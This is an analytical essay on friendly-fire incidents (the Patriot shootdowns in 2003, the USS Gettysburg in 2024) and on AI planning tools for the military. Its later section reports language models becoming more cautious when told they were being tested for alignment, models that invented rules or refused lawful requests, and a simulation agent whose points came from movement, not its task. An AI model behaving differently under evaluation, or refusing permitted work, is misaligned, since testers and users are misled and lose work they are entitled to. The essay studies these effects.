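US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements during the invasion, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, calls the 18 per cent share against friendly aircraft unacceptable. Patriot still did its main job well. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, judged that eight of the nine missile engagements had succeeded and that the ninth probably had. None of those missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

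The coalition flew 41,000 sorties, so the error rate was tiny, at roughly one per 20,000 sorties. The Defense Science Board adds that some 60 batteries were in the area, so they could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If they did so two million times, an error rate of one in a million would be enough to cause two shootings.

A figure of one in 20,000 might reassure a pilot, but a crew about to fire needs to know how often such targets turn out to be friendly. In 2003 nearly one in five were, though 11 cases are too few for a precise estimate. The two figures differ largely because enemy missiles were rare. Trusting largely automatic software makes more sense in a heavy missile attack, when most tracks that look dangerous are real threats. The board concluded that this way of operating was poorly suited to conditions in Iraq.

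### Why Hawley did not blame the crews

Vane asked Hawley's laboratory to explain how the Army had come to a point where such shootings could happen. Hawley's team spent the summer and autumn of 2004 reading investigation documents, interviewing staff and watching Patriot crews train. It concluded that the crews had relied too much on automation, but that the reasons went back years.

In Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), Hawley calls the underlying problem "undisciplined automation". Designers automated every function they could and left people to watch the result and override it when it was wrong, with little attention to whether anyone could do that job reliably. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, argue that supervising a process is a different job from operating it, and that displays, staff selection and training have to reflect this.

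Patriot's designers had also adapted the logic of its automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are many ordinary aircraft and tracks are much easier to confuse. When Patriot entered service in the 1980s, the Army advised against using automatic mode.

Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War made the Army more confident in automatic mode, although critics disputed how many Scuds Patriot had stopped. But *False Alarms and False Targets*, on the Pentagon's Gulf War website GulfLINK, reports that stray signals from friendly radar aircraft, jamming equipment and airport radars produced false targets. Patriot responded to these automatically, without soldiers deciding whether to fire, until units switched to a manual mode. Interference also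 led to the loss of the F/A-18 twelve years later.

Operational tests between the wars also showed that Patriot could misclassify tracks. Hawley reports that software upgrades did not fully fix this and that crew training did not cover it. Meanwhile, the Army used less experienced crews and trained them less. Crews therefore had little reason to think the software might confuse an aircraft with a missile. In Hawley's view, they did what the Army had taught and encouraged them to do.

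The Army's board of inquiry was harsher in the F/A-18 case. It recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it thought he had enough evidence to stop the engagement after the launch. Hawley called this unfair hindsight bias, since the evidence looked much clearer once everyone knew there was no missile. His objection is reasonable, but it does not rule out that someone at the consoles could have acted differently. The crew that fired on the Tornado had a minute to act, and waiting for part of it might have saved the jet. If the missile had been real, though, the crew might have been killed while they waited.

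Hawley had a stake in the diagnosis, because he had warned in a 1992 working paper against relying on automatic mode and the shootings seemed to prove him right. However, the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board investigated separately and also pointed to how the Army had designed, organised and taught the work, so his diagnosis was probably not just a defence of his earlier position.

It also limits how far the West Point result applies to real units. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that personnel could be required by procedure to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, and that the fault would then lie with senior decisions, not operator bias. A cadet who resists wrong advice in a survey could still be sent to a unit that expects operators to follow the system's advice quickly.

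They make a related point about Lavender, the Israeli system for marking suspected militants. Citing 2024 Washington Post reporting, they think early claims that reviewers had only seconds for each check were probably wrong. In their account, the military's use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty commanders had decided to accept. If so, a stricter rule on acceptable uncertainty would have made more difference than a more careful reviewer.

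Hawley does not oppose automation itself. He argues that a crew that insists on approving every step may be overwhelmed when many ballistic missiles arrive together. After 2003, the Army added a setting called Weapon Safe that requires operators to consent to each engagement.

### When one aid changes trust in another

A crew with several aids can judge each one separately or form a general impression of them all. Forming a general impression takes less effort, but it can cause automation bias and algorithm aversion at the same time.

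Suppose one aid's warnings are right 90 per cent of the time and another's only 50 per cent. A crew that does not distinguish between them might act on 70 per cent of each aid's warnings. Out of 100 warnings from the better aid, it would ignore 30, about 27 of them real. Out of 100 from the worse aid, it would act on 70, about 35 of them false. The crew's trust matches the average accuracy of the two aids, but it is too low for the better aid and too high for the worse one.

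Experience with a good system can raise trust in a worse one. Kahn and colleagues (2024) cite a study in which drivers who first used a more capable automated system tended to carry their trust over to other systems, which might be less capable. These drivers used the systems one after another, so the study does not show how someone would treat a good aid and a bad one on the same screen. It also does not show that a poor aid lowers trust in a good one.

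Something similar to the drivers' experience seems to have happened with Patriot's different functions. Intercepting a ballistic missile is a different task from distinguishing a missile from a jet. Patriot's apparent success against Scuds in 1991 was little evidence that it could make that distinction, but it helped convince users that they could trust the whole system. Hawley's account describes an organisation's culture and is not a controlled test, so other influences, such as pressure to react quickly, may have mattered as much.

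Distrust spread after the F/A-18 shooting, when the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. The restriction covered ballistic missiles as well as aircraft, although Patriot had performed well against real ballistic missiles. Hawley writes that there is often too little time to get permission to engage a ballistic missile, and that the decision effectively removed Patriot from combat. The restriction did no harm, because no more missiles came. It was also easier to justify than a crew's vague loss of faith, since the fatal engagement had begun with a false missile track.

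A problem with one aid is sometimes a good reason to doubt another. If a radar is producing false targets, a crew should be wary of every aid that uses its data. Disagreement between systems can also help a crew spot a fault. When the false Patriot targets appeared in January 1991, national surveillance systems gave no warning of a missile launch, so a crew that knew this had a reason to suspect its own radar.

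IFF was much less help in the Tornado case. The Defense Science Board found that encrypted IFF performed very poorly in 2003, as it had in many training exercises. A missing reply should therefore have counted for little, but Patriot had already used the missing reply to classify the track. If the Patriot crew distrusted IFF but trusted the symbol on the screen, they would have been relying on IFF without realising it. To avoid this, they would have needed to know which information went into the symbol, and nothing in the inquiry's account suggests that the screen showed them.

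## How linked systems lose track of who is who

A symbol on a warship's screen, like one on a Patriot console, combines information from several systems, and the crew may not be able to see which ones contributed. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18 jets returning to their aircraft carrier and shot one down. The ship had more ways to recognise the jets than the Patriot crew had for the Tornado, but most were working badly that night.

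### How a dot becomes a friend

Suppose a jet is flying back to its carrier at night, and a nearby cruiser has to identify it. The cruiser's radar sends out pulses and picks up their echoes from the jet. The delay gives the distance, and the direction of the beam gives the bearing and height. After several echoes, the computer can estimate the jet's course and speed and open a track. The track doesn't yet show whose aircraft it is, because the echoes don't contain that information.

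A gap in radar coverage can be hard to notice because empty sky and unsearched sky may look the same on the screen. If a jet flies through such a gap, the computer may drop its track and open a new one when the jet reappears. A ship's crew then sees a new object close by, without the flight history that would have linked it to its carrier.

Next, the ship's IFF equipment queries the jet. The current military version, Mode 5, encrypts its signals so that an enemy cannot easily fake a valid reply. The reply arrives separately from the radar echo, and software has to match it to the right track by comparing direction and distance. If the crew sees no reply, the jet's equipment may be off, the ship's receiver may have failed, or the software may not have displayed a reply that arrived. The crew may not be able to tell these apart. An old reply can also stay on the screen after the jet has moved,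 which could make something else in the same place look friendly.

The data link provides a check that does not depend on the ship's radar or IFF. A jet on Link 16 calculates its own position and broadcasts it with its identity. If these messages stop, the ship's display may keep showing the jet's last reported position or an estimate of its current one. The link can also work for most aircraft while one jet's reports are missing, so a sign that the link is running does not prove that every friendly aircraft is on the screen.

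Software combines data from the linked systems into one track with one label, and a person confirms it by checking whether a returning jet is following the agreed route, looking at the flight schedule or calling the pilot by radio. Human mistakes at this stage can be just as hard to see. If a watch officer wrongly thinks that every friendly aircraft has landed, there may be nothing on the screen to contradict this, and an unidentified track will look like an enemy.

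### Matching reports to tracks

The matching step is the least visible to the crew. In a simple version, the software predicts where a jet should be, draws a circle, called a gate, around that point and accepts any radar track inside it as the same jet.

Suppose the gate has a radius of 2 kilometres and the jet flies at 200 metres per second. Its last position report is 20 seconds old, so the software predicts that it is now 4 kilometres further along its old course. But the jet made a right-angled turn just after that report and is really 4 kilometres off to the side. Ignoring the time the turn took, the distance between the prediction and the jet is:

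√(4² + 4²) = 5.7 kilometres

The jet is well outside the gate, so the software treats the report and the radar track as two different objects. The screen shows a friendly aircraft where there is none and an unknown aircraft where the jet is.

A gate of 6 kilometres would have prevented this error but would cause others. A hostile missile 5 kilometres from the predicted position would also fall inside it and could be given the jet's friendly label. Two aircraft that fly close together and then separate can swap labels. Real systems reduce these errors by also comparing height, speed and course over several reports. They cannot eliminate them, because a gate narrow enough to exclude all other objects will sometimes exclude the friendly aircraft too.

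Many US warships also use Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), a network that merges radar measurements from several ships and aircraft into shared tracks, so one ship's radar can fill a gap in another's. The software must also match IFF replies to these tracks. If it fails, the crew gets a very precise track of a friendly jet, but nothing on the track identifies the jet as friendly.

Each ship may also end up with a different picture. The same jet can be labeled friendly on the carrier's screens and unknown on the cruiser's, or it can have two track numbers. Confusion over track numbers also played a part in the USS Vincennes incident in 1988. Crews who assume they share one picture have little reason to compare labels over the radio.

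### What was wrong on USS Gettysburg

Gettysburg was the air defence commander for a group of ships led by the carrier USS Harry S. Truman. TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* reports that after a major upgrade, the cruiser's Aegis combat system was among the most modern in service. But CAPSS (2026), an Indian think tank that studies air power, writes that the ship deployed with known problems in its IFF, CEC and Link 16. Business Insider reports that early in the deployment the Navy identified "significant degradation" in the cruiser's ability to exchange and combine tracks with other units.

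Most of the public details come from journalists' accounts of the Navy's 152-page investigation report. The Navy released the report in December 2025, but Breaking Defense (2025) describes the public version as heavily redacted. The journalists describe the same main faults, which affected nearly every step of identification.

| Source of information | What was wrong |
|---|---|
| The cruiser's main radar | Reduced coverage while a helicopter landed, until shortly before the shots |
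| The E-2D Hawkeye, a radar aircraft overhead | Problems with its radar |
| IFF | Old replies on the screen, Mode 5 replies not displayed, and replies not matched to CEC tracks |
| Link 16 | Down for about three hours that evening, with frequent losses in the preceding days, and a fault affecting aircraft's reports of their own positions |
| The flight plan | The cruiser took no part in planning the strikes, and the watch team did not understand how the aircraft would return |
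| The previous watch | The incoming team did not know about the IFF fault |

TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which gives the fullest account of the equipment, reports that several people who had stood watch told investigators the IFF failures came and went. An intermittent fault is probably more dangerous than a complete one, because a crew that gets a few good replies may conclude that the equipment works.

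The Link 16 outage cannot by itself explain why the returning jets had no friendly label. According to Air Force Times, the link went down at about 6 pm UTC and came back just after 9 pm. The cruiser fired at 11.25 pm, more than two hours later. The outage may still have contributed, since the ship would have missed the position reports of jets flying during those hours. The investigators also listed a problem with aircraft's own position reports, which could have continued after the link as a whole recovered.

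### How "unknown" became "missile"

The strike group launched its first attacks on the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, at about 5 pm UTC on 21 December. The Houthis fired back sooner than the Americans expected. The strike group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, and more drones were reported in the air, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*, so the crew had good reason to expect another missile.

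Commanders responded by sending some of the strike jets to hunt for drones and missiles. Captain Justin Hodges, Gettysburg's commander, was surprised and called his superiors to voice concern. According to Air Force Times, some radio messages later went unanswered as the jets were returning, and people on the cruiser came to believe that all the jets had landed. Two jets still flying appeared as "unknown".

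At about the same time, a new team took over in the cruiser's combat information centre, the room where the crew tracks aircraft and controls weapons. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know about the IFF malfunction, and that the investigators thought "multiple data points" should still have shown the crew that the jets were friendly.

Whether a crew knows about an IFF fault greatly changes what a missing reply means. Suppose that, on such a night, there are 20 friendly jets for every missile, and that working IFF fails to get a reply from a friendly jet only 2 per cent of the time. A missile never gives a valid reply. The chance that a silent track is a missile is then:

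1 ÷ (1 + 20 × 0.02) = 71%

Now suppose the ship's IFF has a fault and misses half the replies from friendly jets. With the same silent track, the chance is:

1 ÷ (1 + 20 × 0.5) = 9%

These figures are invented, but they show how much one sentence at the handover might have changed. A team that assumed the IFF was working would have taken a missing reply as strong evidence of a missile, while a team that knew about the fault would have treated it as weak evidence and looked for something better. The belief that everyone had landed made matters worse, because it reduced the expected number of friendly jets in the air from 20 to zero, which implied that any unknown object flying towards the carrier was a threat.

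*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, an essay on the naval blog Station HYPO, says that as a further safeguard, the ship automatically sends a Mode 5 query before any missile launch, and the system will not fire at a target that gives a valid reply. If this is right, the ship did not register a valid reply from either jet. Both jets could have had broken equipment, but a fault on the cruiser is a more likely explanation, particularly as its IFF had been failing for weeks. Because the safeguard blocks a shot only when the ship registers a valid reply, a fault that hides the reply removes the block without warning anyone.

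### Two shots and almost five minutes

Gettysburg fired two SM-2 missiles between 11.25 and 11.26 pm UTC, when it was already 22 December in the Red Sea. The first flew towards an F/A-18 that carried fuel for other jets. Its two crew members watched the launch and at first thought the ship was aiming at a drone. The missile then turned towards them, and they ejected just before it hit. A rescue team recovered them both.

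The other jet had taken fuel from the first shortly before. Its pilot tried to outrun the second missile using the afterburners, and both crew members came close to ejecting. TWZ reports that the missile burned out and passed one or two plane lengths behind them, which fits the distance of about 100 feet in The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). AP instead reports that the ship stopped the missile shortly before impact. If AP is right, somebody on the cruiser corrected the mistake in time to save the second crew, but the aircrew's own account suggests that luck is the more likely explanation.

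At 11.25 the strike group's military lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what the group had earlier identified as a cruise missile. A voice on the radio then said, "Stop shooting at us." At least one of the group's screens outside the cruiser was therefore showing the correct identity at about the time the cruiser was firing.

Even so, the strike group's battle watch captain, the officer running its watch, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. Most of that delay came after both launches, so an order at the end of it could not have saved the first jet. The delay still mattered because the cruiser had also targeted a third friendly jet. TWZ also reports that people ignored or did not hear some calls to cease fire.

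The investigators found that the admiral in charge of the group should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. The launches were at most about a minute apart, so he would have had to notice the error, understand it and get an order through almost at once. The criticism is more convincing if it also covers the earlier part of the evening, when there was time to find out which aircraft were still flying.

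### Equipment, training or command?

The Navy's short public explanation gives little sign of an equipment failure. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little training together, a lack of cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser (speaking up, and intervening if necessary, when a colleague seems to be making a mistake). It does not mention IFF, Link 16 or radar. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed, although its own account includes malfunctions in the IFF and in the Hawkeye's radar.

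Good evidence supports the Navy's explanation. The cruiser had operated with the strike group for only seven of the 45 days before the shooting. Before the deployment, a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day exercise for the whole group to two days. One strike group official told investigators that they never had time to find out what did not work and try something else. More time together would probably have taught the cruiser's crew what the carrier's jets normally did on their way home, which is useful to know when the labels are wrong.

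Other ships had the same weakness, which is the strongest argument against blaming the equipment alone. At the Navy's press briefing, an unnamed officer said the IFF problem affected the whole surface fleet and more than 30 warships had taken part in the fighting. Business Insider calls the Gettysburg shooting the most serious friendly-fire incident of the Red Sea campaign. Other crews therefore seem to have worked with a similar fault without shooting down a jet. But the officer did not say how often the fault appeared on each ship, and it may have been unusually bad on Gettysburg.

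The equipment failure also mattered. A well-trained crew might have questioned the "unknown" labels, but a working IFF system would probably have prevented them, and the automatic query before launch would have been another safeguard. Either a working IFF system or a watch team that knew it was broken might have saved the jet.

Investigators judged that Hodges's decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to him. They also found that he had low situation awareness, that earlier decisions, some outside his control, had constrained him, and that his team could not help him recover. The Navy relieved him of command in January 2025. As with the Patriot tactical director in 2003, "available" may be a demanding standard, because information can be somewhere on a ship without reaching the person who needs it in the minute before a launch. But Hodges was also responsible for how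 his own ship handled faults and handovers, so this is only a partial defence.

The investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working, and AP reports that they faulted the watch team for relying too much on technology. This looks like automation bias, but telling the team to be more sceptical would have been poor advice on its own, because a crew can't judge how far to trust its equipment if nobody tells it that the equipment is failing.

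Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, accepted part of the blame when he signed off the investigation. He wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk that had built up from the strike group's equipment and lack of proficiency. That failure is probably the best single explanation. A ship can operate with unreliable IFF if the data link is good and the crew knows the flight plan, or with a poor data link if IFF works. Each fault may have looked tolerable to whoever was responsible for it, but nobody with the authority to keep the ship out of combat, or to restrict when it could fire, considered them all together.

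### Repairs across the fleet

By December 2025 the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the shooting, according to the officers at the briefing. This figure covers Aegis faults in general, so the IFF repair alone may have cost much less. The officers praised the contractors' speed but said the software repairs were still in progress. They also listed 15 changes to combat training.

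The fault was fleet-wide, which raises a question about how the Navy had been collecting reports. TWZ writes that information about the failures on Gettysburg did not travel properly up the chain of command. If crews on other ships also treated missing IFF replies as a local nuisance, each would have had only a small piece of the evidence for a fleet-wide problem. The Navy had many chances to find the fault during more than a year of combat before December 2024.

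Fixing the software should make correct labels more common, but it could also make crews less likely to question a wrong one. The next fault may be in a different part of the system, and a new watch will be no better prepared for it if nobody mentions it at the handover.

### Shootings between allies

Identification is harder when two countries' forces fly in the same airspace, because they have to exchange codes, flight plans and tracks across separate systems. In February 2024 a German warship in the Red Sea mistakenly fired at an American MQ-9 Reaper drone. According to Business Insider, the missiles never reached the drone because the ship's radar malfunctioned.

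Apparent friendly fire also brought down three US F-15E fighters over Kuwait in March 2026, during the war with Iran. Faulty equipment on board could explain the loss of one jet, as it partly did with the Tornado, but three jets would rarely develop the same fault by chance. A shared cause is more plausible, such as wrong codes in all three, a fault in the shooter's equipment or a crew that did not know friendly jets were nearby. Or perhaps the identification equipment worked and somebody fired without waiting for it.

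These possibilities call for different remedies, and an investigator cannot distinguish between them by the outcome alone. Showing that the Kuwait shootings had the same cause as the one in the Red Sea would require knowing what the shooter's screen displayed, whether the jets received a query and whether they answered. Without that evidence, the main known similarity is that in both cases people fired at their own side during an enemy attack.

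### Would AI have made a difference?

The faults on Gettysburg were in conventional automation (radar, IFF, data links and the software that combines them). None of the accounts of the investigation attributes the misidentification of the jets to a machine-learning model. The shooting is therefore not evidence that AI identifies aircraft badly or that it would have done better.

An error in shared tracks can also mislead AI systems that use them. In this case, a model that ranks threats or suggests targets would have received an unknown object heading for the carrier, with no IFF reply. It might have ranked the object as a serious threat, and the crew could have mistaken the repeated error for independent confirmation.

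An AI model could also have helped, if it had received the right data. Several jets failing to reply on the same evening suggests a fault on the ship, and software could look for that pattern with or without AI. The cruiser's own helicopter was landing on its deck shortly before the shots. Everyone on board knew the helicopter was friendly, so a simple program could have checked whether the ship was receiving a valid IFF reply from it.

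## Plans and advice generated by AI models

Radar, IFF and data links help a crew work out what an object is. Armed forces also want AI models to suggest what to do about it. The suggestion is often a course of action, a proposed plan for meeting a military task. A staff usually prepares several and compares them before the commander chooses one.

### From an order to a plan

Suppose a headquarters has to destroy a missile launcher before nightfall. The staff give a language model the commander's order, a list of aircraft and weapons, the positions of enemy air defences and a weather report. They may add extracts from military manuals so that the plan follows the usual format. The model writes a plan by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025) describes COA-GPT, an early system of this kind, which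 took a mission as text or images and returned courses of action within seconds.

Other software may then draw the routes on a map, calculate the fuel or run the plan through a simulator. Without that step, a language model can write that a tanker will meet the bombers at 18.40 when the tanker cannot get there in time.

Some planning models learn by trial and error in a simulator and use no language. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a prototype at West Point that plans an attack by a squad of about ten soldiers on an enemy squad in a digital copy of a training village. The software gained points for killing enemies and for moving closer to them, and lost points for its own casualties. It had to finish within six hours, on a computer costing $4,000 to $5,000, because a small unit has little time and equipment for planning.

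After nearly four hours of training, the average score had levelled off at about 7.75 points, but the squad had not killed anyone. Corbett thinks the software settled too early on a mediocre approach. Another possible cause is the scoring rules, under which a squad that killed nobody could gain points only by moving closer, at 0.002 points per decision. Over 5,000 decisions, that could add up to 10 points, about as many as for killing ten enemies. Corbett tried five versions, and the one with the highest score also killed nobody.

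The prototype was more useful for replaying a leader's existing plan, because it could estimate how long a march would take and where the shooting would start, though its simulated soldiers could not take cover inside buildings. Corbett now wants the software to start from the leader's plan and improve it, but has not tested this.

### Mistakes that read well

A faulty plan may be fluent and nearly all correct, unlike a radar's false alarm, which is a dot where there should be none. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the US Air Force's tests of planning software, gives the example of a plan that uses an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. An officer who knows these weapons might spot the problem at once, but someone else could miss it even after reading the plan twice.

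A language model can also give reasons for its plan, but those reasons are weak evidence that the plan is sound. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, cites research in which models' explanations left out the cues that had changed their answers.

Chupilkin's own experiment shows how easily a model's answer can change. He asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to act as a national leader and rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a war. The 32 scenarios combined high and low values of five factors, such as the chance of success and the number of civilian victims. Each model rated every scenario ten times as written and ten times with one extra sentence at the start: "You are tested for alignment with human values".

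That sentence cut the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and all 20 models became less willing to start a war. Without the sentence, the chance of success had the largest effect on the ratings of 17 models, while with it, civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12. The order changed mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support. The weight they gave to civilian deaths did not clearly increase overall.

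No staff officer is likely to type that sentence, and rating an imaginary war is very different from planning an air strike. Chupilkin also did not register the study in advance. But the result is a problem for anyone who tests a model before buying it, because a model that gives cautious answers in an obvious safety test may give less cautious ones in actual use.

Other changes to a request can also affect a model's advice. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) summarises a study in which models made different decisions when researchers reworded a simulated crisis or ran the same one again. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English. In the simulated crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, played patiently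 when there was no time limit but took nuclear gambles when there was a deadline, as there is in most military plans.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) reports that individual models phrased their answers in much the same way from one simulation to the next. This may make a changed decision harder to notice, since two plans can use the same vocabulary but send aircraft along different routes. Staff can run the same request several times and compare the decisions rather than the wording. If five runs produce five different choices of weapon, the choice needs a closer look, but matching answers may all contain the same mistake.

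*ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test based on military doctrine, found AI models more reliable at picking out facts, such as signs of hostile intent, than at weighing competing values when the facts were uncertain. Some models invented rules, and others refused lawful requests.

A model that works well in a data centre may not be the one available in the field. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. The leading commercial models mostly complied with the laws of war, but small models designed to run on portable equipment had violation rates of nearly 70 per cent. Performance also fell sharply when the researchers removed information or compressed the models to fit smaller computers. A unit cut off by jamming might therefore have to rely on a weaker model just when it knows least about the enemy. Asking the models to reason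 step by step before answering reduced violations.

### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has tested planning software in a series of experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. The participants were mainly battle managers, who direct aircraft and match them to tasks. Software developers watched them work, built tools for them and compared the results, usually within two weeks.

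US and Canadian personnel took part in the first round of DASH in April 2025 (Henley, 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*). British personnel joined them for the third round. Six companies and one military team built the tools in each of the later rounds. In May 2026, a larger experiment called MASH linked tools for three tasks and added members of the US Space Force.

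| Round | Task | People alone | With AI tools | Plans judged workable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | Deciding what actions are possible | No time published | Seven times as fast | No more mistakes than people |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Matching weapons to targets | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | About the same as people |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Planning across air, sea, space and cyber | About 19 minutes | Under a minute | 48% for people, 97% for the best tool |
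| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | One task in 50 to 60 minutes | Five or six tasks in the same time | No share published |

The figures for DASH-2 come from General Claude. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) uses them to calculate that the software was about 400 times as fast as humans, but this figure counts every plan, including those that would not work. General Claude said the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable" and that a person would still have to check them.

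The official account was more enthusiastic. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that the tools were about as accurate as people, and that one small change would have raised one tool's share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to over 90. Both accounts can be right if people also made many mistakes, because the software could then match their accuracy and still produce plenty of bad plans.

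People made many mistakes in the Air Force's DASH-3 experiment. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 48 per cent of the human plans and 97 per cent of the machine plans were judged viable. He also quotes Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiments, as saying his team saw no hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant output. The Air Force judged the plans itself. In its public accounts, it did not name the judges, define a viable plan, or say how many plans the judges assessed and whether they knew which ones came from a machine.

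### Why the third round went so well

In DASH-3, the 97 per cent figure is for the best of several AI tools, while the 48 per cent figure appears to describe the human plans as a whole. The two figures therefore do not show that AI is twice as good as military planners. A fairer comparison would set the best tool against the best human team, or the average tool against the average team.

The task was also unusually hard for the people involved. Ohlund said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the organisers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems and put participants under stress. Most knew air operations, but they also had to protect a drifting Navy ship and investigate a strange radio signal. One had only two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Participants had to absorb about 20 pages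 of briefing documents and use unclassified substitutes for their normal data.

The software received the same documents, but the company behind the best tool had first put the data into a consistent format, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance for the algorithm. This preparation is reasonable if the same data will be useful for months, but it would be harder to repeat during a war, when a new weapon or a damaged airfield can change the data overnight.

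Limited simulation of weather may be another reason for the improvement. General Claude had cited cloud as something the DASH-2 tools failed to account for. The DASH-3 simulation did not fully include weather, and organisers announced effects such as airfield closures by hand. The tools may have improved since July, but DASH-3 was a weak test of whether they could handle cloud.

MASH came closer to real work because each tool depended on the one before it, so a wrong choice of target action could lead to an unsuitable weapon and then to an elaborate plan for using it. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* quotes Captain Adam Sochia, who said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier and could now do five or six with the tool. Some of that gain could have come from a week's practice. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple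 AI tools* reports that the Air Force was still analysing the data, so it is too early to say what share of the plans would have worked.

### What checking costs

A fast plan saves time only if checking it does not take too long:

time saved = time to plan by hand − (time to generate + time to check)

Suppose a staff can write three plans by hand in 16 minutes, or have software write ten in eight seconds. These are the speeds from DASH-2. If an officer needs three minutes to check each of the software's plans, which is an invented figure, the result is:

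16 − (0.13 + 10 × 3) = −14 minutes

The staff would lose 14 minutes by using the software. Handwritten plans may need checking too, but at three minutes each, the total would be 25 minutes, still five less than with the software. The software does produce ten checked plans instead of three, which may be worth the extra time if the commander needs that many.

There are several ways to reverse the result:

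| What the officer checks | Checking time | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| All ten plans | 30 minutes | −14 minutes |
| Five plans chosen at random | 15 minutes | 1 minute |
| Four plans, after software rejects six | 12 minutes | 4 minutes |
| All ten, after software cuts each check to one minute | 10 minutes | 6 minutes |
| One plan after another until one works, if 70% do | About 4 minutes on average | About 12 minutes |

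Stopping at the first workable plan saves the most time, but the average depends on mistakes in different plans being independent. If the model has overlooked the cloud in all ten plans, the officer will spend half an hour rejecting every one. The first workable plan may also be much worse than the tenth.

Automatic checks are good at finding violations of clear rules. Software can reject a route that needs more fuel than the aircraft carries, or an infrared weapon when the forecast is cloudy. It can do this for ten plans or 10,000 with little extra work for the staff. Judging whether a plan meets the commander's purpose, or whether the target justifies the risk to civilians, is harder to automate. An automatic check can also miss the model's mistake if both use the same out-of-date map.

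Random sampling is better suited to judging a tool than to approving a particular plan. In DASH-2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour. At three minutes per solution, an officer would need 300 hours to check 6,000 but only five to check a random 100. If 70 of those 100 worked, the share of all the tool's solutions that work would probably be between about 61 and 79 per cent. That estimate would help the Air Force decide whether to buy the tool, but somebody would still have to check the plan a commander wanted to use.

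Even if checks took no time or effort, generating courses of action 400 times faster would not make the whole planning process 400 times faster. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that this is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out. If all 13 took equally long, doing one instantly would shorten the process by less than 8 per cent. The other steps may take more or less time, and companies are building tools for them too.

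### Arguments for and against using the plans

The best argument for these tools is that people plan badly under pressure. If about half the human plans in DASH-3 were unworkable, even a flawed tool could be an improvement. A tool can also keep more options open. Ohlund gives the example of a bomber that could approach a target from several directions, each with its own risks and need for tankers and other support. A tired staff might work out only one route properly, while software can prepare alternatives in case that route becomes too dangerous.

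Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force research psychologist, makes a similar case in the Dayton Daily News article *Air Force advances AI tools*. She admits the tools are "not perfect" but says participants preferred them to their current methods and wanted them immediately. She also expects people and machines together to outperform either alone.

DASH-3's published results are not enough to test that prediction, because they give the share of plans judged correct for people and for machines, but not for machine-generated plans that people had corrected. If a tool is right 97 per cent of the time, an officer can improve few of its plans and could spoil many. But the officer may notice something that the judges did not count, such as a recently opened school near the target. Independent experts could test the prediction by scoring each plan before and after an officer changes it.

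Critics argue that these tools are not ready. *ARMOR 2025* calls it premature to use general-purpose language models for military decision support without additional controls. It recommends a separate program that checks compliance with doctrine and passes uncertain cases to a person. Ohlund also said that none of the six tools he discussed with Breaking Defense was ready for planning staffs to use in operations. Critics and developers agree more about whether today's tools are ready than about how soon better ones will arrive.

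Even an accurate model may narrow the options an officer considers. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) distinguishes software that improves a commander's view of the battlefield from software that shapes the commander's choices. An officer who receives ten attack plans will probably compare only those ten, even though the best choice may be to wait. An officer who sketches a plan before seeing them might be more likely to notice a missing option.

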